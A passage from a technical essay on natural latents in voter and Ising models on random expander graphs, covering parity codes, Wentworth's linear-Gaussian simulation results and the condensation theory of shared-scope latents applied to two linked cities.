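For a fixed entropy H(Λ), both errors fall by the same amount whenever Λ becomes more informative about the groups. A program can therefore maximise a single quantity at each value of H(Λ) and then choose among those values. This quantity measures how good a candidate is, but the number of candidate functions still grows doubly exponentially with the number of voters.

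### Where the search fails

This problem occurs in the parity code that gives every voter an even number of active links. In a random network of a million voters with four contacts each, the natural latent between two halves of the network has more than 33,000 bits. But every constraint in a typical code of this kind involves at least four links, so any two links are independent, all the covariances are zero, and the linear search finds nothing.

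That answer is correct for small, distant groups, which share no information, but badly wrong for halves. The data do contain the latent, and a program designed to look for parities can extract it by solving linear equations modulo 2. It needs slightly more than a million snapshots, one for each free bit in the code plus a few extra. This method fails if the records contain errors. Testing every set of four links would still reveal the rules, but there are about 7 × 10²³ such sets. Recovering longer parities from noisy data is harder still, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that difficulty.

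Expansion gives no help here. The ferromagnet is easy because the sign leaves a trace in every pair of voters.

### Wentworth's linear-Gaussian simulation

Wentworth's 2021 simulation used the linear version of step 2, with compact neighbourhoods instead of scattered groups. He placed 50,000 variables on a plane and linked them by a Delaunay triangulation, which joins each point to its immediate neighbours to form a mesh of triangles. The noise was Gaussian, and he drew the link weights from a normal distribution with variance ⅔, which puts the system near its threshold.

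He then picked three neighbourhoods at random, two of which contained 109 and 129 variables, and computed the singular values of the covariance matrices between them:

| Singular value | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| Second | 122 | 59 billion |
| Third | 0.19 | 251 million |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| Fifth | 0.0002 | 15 |

Wentworth trusted singular values only down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest. He estimated that at most seven were real for the first pair and at most eight for the second, and probably only three for each. The two leading summaries of neighbourhood 1 were nearly the same for both partners, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a neighbourhood increased the number of variables on its boundary but not the number of summaries, so the summaries were not just a list of boundary variables.

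Raw covariances depend on the scale of the variables, which differed enormously across this network, so a tiny singular value can still represent a lot of information. A better measure is the correlation ρ between matching summaries after rescaling each neighbourhood's variables by their covariance matrix, because each pair then contributes −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

The triangulation has no long-range links, which is a bigger limitation for this question. Its main result tests the older, distance-based account of abstraction and gives no evidence about expanders. Only Wentworth's brief trial on random graphs is relevant to expanders, and it produced larger and less consistent summaries.

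Network size may explain part of that difference. If those graphs had about six links per variable, as the triangulation does, two neighbourhoods of 110 variables would have, on average, about one direct link and several two-step routes between them. Each short route can add its own summary. The extra summaries might then be the kind of leak that spoils mediation between large groups. They should become rarer in a larger network with neighbourhoods of the same size.

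In the September 2021 update, Wentworth reported that he had given up on extending the linear method to more realistic systems. Chaos erases information through the large-scale shape of a system's motion, and a linear approximation describes only a small region of that shape.

A direct test of the counter-argument would vary only the shortcuts. The experimenter could start with the triangulation and redirect a growing fraction of its links to randomly chosen variables, much as Barrat and Weigt did with their ring. Redirecting links also moves the threshold, so the experimenter would have to readjust the weights each time to stay equally far from it. Otherwise, a stronger shared summary might come from being deeper in the ordered phase. For several neighbourhood sizes, the experimenter would measure the number of summaries, their agreement across partners and the dependence that remains after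 removing them. Earlier results for the Ising model suggest that shortcuts should help small neighbourhoods and harm large ones, with the change at a size of order √n.

It would be worth repeating the test with Ising spins, because a linear-Gaussian system has no separate phases.

### Two expanders with separate signs

Real populations often consist of several well-connected communities with few links between them, and each community may have its own leading party. A single natural latent over all the districts represents this structure poorly. Condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat introduced in 2025, allows latents that only some of the parts share.

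Each latent in condensation has a scope, the set of observed variables to which it contributes. The latents whose scopes include a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the scoring with the example of an information desk. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. A fact written in two notebooks is counted twice when the clerk needs both, and a notebook with too many tags is often fetched when it isn't needed.

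In the mathematical version, the score for a question about a set of variables is the sum of the conditional entropies of all latents whose scopes overlap the set. Each latent is conditioned on the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. The score is at least the joint entropy of the variables in the set. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every set.

Now suppose there are two cities, East and West, each a random network of 500,000 voters with three contacts per voter and β = 0.6, and we poll ten scattered groups of 30 voters in each. With no links between the cities, their signs are independent. The 20 groups have no natural latent in the strong sense, because mediation requires both signs and no group reveals both. In the right condensation, the scope of East's sign is the ten eastern groups, the scope of West's sign is the ten western groups, and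 the scope of anything peculiar to one group is that group alone. Answering any question then takes almost exactly as many bits as its entropy. If both signs had all 20 groups as their scope, each question about a single city would take one more bit.

We can work out what happens when we add links between randomly chosen voters in the two cities. If m is the average spin in a city that A leads, each link multiplies the odds that the cities have the same leader by

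(1 + m² tanh β)/(1 − m² tanh β),

which is 1.67 at β = 0.6.

| Links between the cities | Chance of the same leader | Extra bits with separate scopes, for questions about both cities | Extra bits with shared scopes, for questions about one city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At equilibrium, ten links between the cities are enough for each city's sign to nearly determine the other's, even though each city has 750,000 internal links, while with about four, neither separate scopes nor a combined scope works well. But if the cities start with different leaders and voters reconsider one at a time, each city can keep its own leader for an exponentially long time, and separate scopes remain the better description.

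Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, proved several links between condensations and natural latents. We can obtain a weak natural latent over any set of variables from a good condensation by collecting every latent that contributes to more than one of those variables. For all 20 groups, this gives the pair of signs, which we can still recover after dropping any one group. We get a strong natural latent if nearly all the information the variables share is in latents that contribute to all of them. East's sign meets this condition for the ten eastern groups.

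Finding the scopes is a separate problem. Twenty groups have 1,048,575 possible scopes, and each further group doubles the number. The theory gives a score for a proposed condensation but no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, assigned each latent to the variables with which it had mutual information. In a test with eight variables and seven planted concepts, this rule and a standard method for extracting features from neural networks achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement in the score. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim, that two good condensations contain the same concepts.

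The two-region search can find the scopes in the example with less computation. Running it on all 190 pairs of groups would sort the groups into two blocks, one for each city, as long as the cities have very few links between them.

Condensation doesn't solve the mediation problem for large districts. If we cut one expander of a million voters into 50 random districts of 20,000, each of the 1,225 pairs of districts shares about 200 bits beyond the sign. A latent for each pair would have to contain those bits, but neither district determines them, so the score stays poor. On a grid, compact districts share such information mainly with their immediate neighbours.

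Grids have a different difficulty near their threshold. Large areas that favour one party contain smaller islands that favour the other, and this happens at every scale. A latent for a large area is hard to separate cleanly from a latent for an island inside it, so Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, names this case as an open test for the theory. An expander should have fewer of these intermediate latents, because an island there must have a number of disagreeing links proportional to its size.
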